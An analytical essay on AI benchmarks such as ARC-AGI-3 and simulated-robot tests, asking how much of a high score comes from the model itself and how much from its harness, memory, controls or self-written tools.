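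Several companies have since caught up. By 22 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model to reach 100%, though users were still reporting faults. ARC Prize's list is a poor guide to the speed of progress because it mixes scores from different harnesses. GPT-6's entry matches its Provider Adapter score, while GPT-5.6's is the Standard score of 7.8%.

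These results are strong evidence that current systems can learn some unfamiliar games from very little experience. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

A model may also score highly because it was trained on similar puzzles. ARC Prize believes that models' training data included many puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks. As evidence, it cites a Gemini 3 model that referred to the right colours for a puzzle although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. The private ARC-AGI-3 games are harder to prepare for, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games of the same general kind. The score would then measure skill at such games more than general learning ability.

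### Should the tools count?

Whether a high score with tools shows intelligence depends on the definition of intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025), which Goldfeder and colleagues quote, requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper scores separate abilities, such as memory and reasoning.

Anyone who scores abilities separately has reason to be wary of tools, because a tool can hide a missing ability. A model that can't learn anything permanently may seem to have a good memory if the harness puts a whole archive into its context window. A model that often misremembers facts may seem knowledgeable if it can look them up. These weaknesses will reappear when the archive no longer fits or the search finds nothing.

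When a person multiplies two three-digit numbers with pen and paper, the paper holds the intermediate results. An examiner who scores abilities separately would therefore give credit for knowing the method but none for working memory. A psychologist checking whether the person has a memory problem needs to know that the paper was used, but an employer looking for a bookkeeper doesn't.

Yudkowsky's definition is closer to the employer's view. If intelligence is the ability to steer outcomes, we should measure whatever does the steering, which here is the person together with the paper. The same rule would rank a bookkeeper with a calculator above a prodigy without one. That ranking is correct about who will finish the accounts first, but it doesn't show who would do better if both had calculators.

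Taking away every aid also biases the test. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that it would be unfair to put a language model's server in a desert without electricity and conclude from the model's failure that it lacks general intelligence.

The boundary between a model and its tools also moves. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, step-by-step reasoning began as a technique that outside researchers wrapped around GPT-3. OpenAI later developed the idea into its o1 model. If we count only what is inside the model, the same technique went from being a tool to being an ability within a few years. Outsiders can't always check where the boundary is, either. ARC Prize gives models no tools in its official tests, but it can't see whether a company's system uses its own tools before replying.

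For the argument from brain size, it is more useful to ask what a tool already contains than whether it lies inside the system's boundary. A person using blank paper has to supply everything written on it, whereas a crib sheet comes with someone else's thinking.

ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses after they had seen three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on all 25. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke. In another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The harness seems to have supplied a strategy that worked in only one of the two games, so the 97.1% score depended heavily on the people who wrote the harness.

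### Changing the model but not the tools

The most direct way to find out how much the model contributes is to give different models the same tools. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, did this in November 2026 with a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that nine language models controlled the robot by writing code, while a separate program kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself. The test then used rooms with different layouts and lighting.

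GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, compared with 46.1 for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5, and Fable 5.1 scored 29.1. All the models started with the same robot and controls, so these differences must come mainly from the models, including how well each used its practice runs.

A test like this is less informative when every model fails. None of the nine got any laundry into the washing machine, and they put only five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts. They had trouble grasping things, and got boxes onto a shelf only by squeezing them between the robot's palms. The models may have been bad at using fingers, or the robot's hands and controls may have been too hard for anyone to use. The testers would have to change the controls to find out which.

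For a language model, a robot body is also a fairly unfamiliar tool. Chollet raised a similar problem when he doubted that a human brain could learn to use an octopus's limbs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives scores on RoboDojo, which uses a simulated two-armed robot, of 64.9% for Fable 5.2, 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic says, in a statement quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, that the general-purpose models ran on the same harness and that Fable 5.2 also beat most systems built specifically to control robots.

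Anthropic adds that Fable 5.2 has improved even at robot tasks that nobody explicitly trained it on. If that is right, some of its ability carries over to new equipment. But the claim comes from the developer, and a model can learn a lot about robots from ordinary text and code. A stricter test would use a machine with controls that the testers had just invented.

### Changing the tools but not the model

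OpenAI's July experiment kept the model the same and changed its memory. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness. When OpenAI preserved its reasoning and turned on compaction, the model scored 38.3% and produced a sixth as many tokens. The official score evidently understated what the model could do.

We can combine this with the September results to compare the effects of a better model and better memory. In the Standard harness, replacing Sol with Astra raised the score on the private games from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 55 points. Better memory added 25 points for Sol on the public games and 36 for Astra on the private ones. Both changes had a large effect, but the better model had the larger one.

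This is some evidence against the view that progress comes mostly from better harnesses. It doesn't show that size was responsible, because a new model usually differs from an old one in its training as well. We also can't use these scores to work out how the effects of brain and tools multiply, because scores are capped at 100%. Sol's score almost tripled with better memory, but Astra's could not have done so, because it started at 62.7%.

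Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims an even larger effect. It says Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness, compared with the official 30.16%. But *Schema* (2026) notes that the private games are not available for general academic use, so the two scores probably come from different games. The public games are easier, and ARC Prize has shown that a harness can score 100% on them by replaying the moves of human players.

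A robotics experiment avoids this problem because the task stayed the same. Robocurve had Astra use robotic arms to stand three bottles upright, first with its original controls and then with new ones that let it change the arms' speed and send several commands at once. Laurente-Ticong gives the results:

| | Original controls | New controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
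| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average cost of running the model | $164.34 | $12.72 |

There were only ten attempts with each set of controls, but if the controls made no difference, all five failures would have happened with the original controls only about 1.6% of the time. With those controls, Astra had to wait for another round of its own processing before each new command. Someone who saw only the ten attempts with the original controls might have attributed the failures to a lack of skill, when the interface probably caused them.

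### Systems that build their own tools

People make tools as well as use them, and a test can require a machine to do the same. ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run its own programs while playing games. In one game, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then wrote one for the rules of combat, one for the guards' patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. For longer games, it wrote small software libraries.

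ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, since the human testers had no code interpreter, and that is the right way to compare Astra with those testers. But Astra was given an empty workspace and a programming language, not a maze solver, and that is closer to having blank paper than a crib sheet. It learned programming from code that people had written, much as an engineer learns from teachers and textbooks.

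Researchers could separate the ability to make a tool from the ability to use it by giving Astra's finished programs to a weaker model. If the weaker model then played nearly as well as Astra, most of the skill would be in the programs, and Astra's advantage would be its ability to write them. If the weaker model still played badly, using the programs well must also take ability. Researchers could then give both models an empty workspace and a new game, and count how many moves each needed before its own programs predicted the game correctly.
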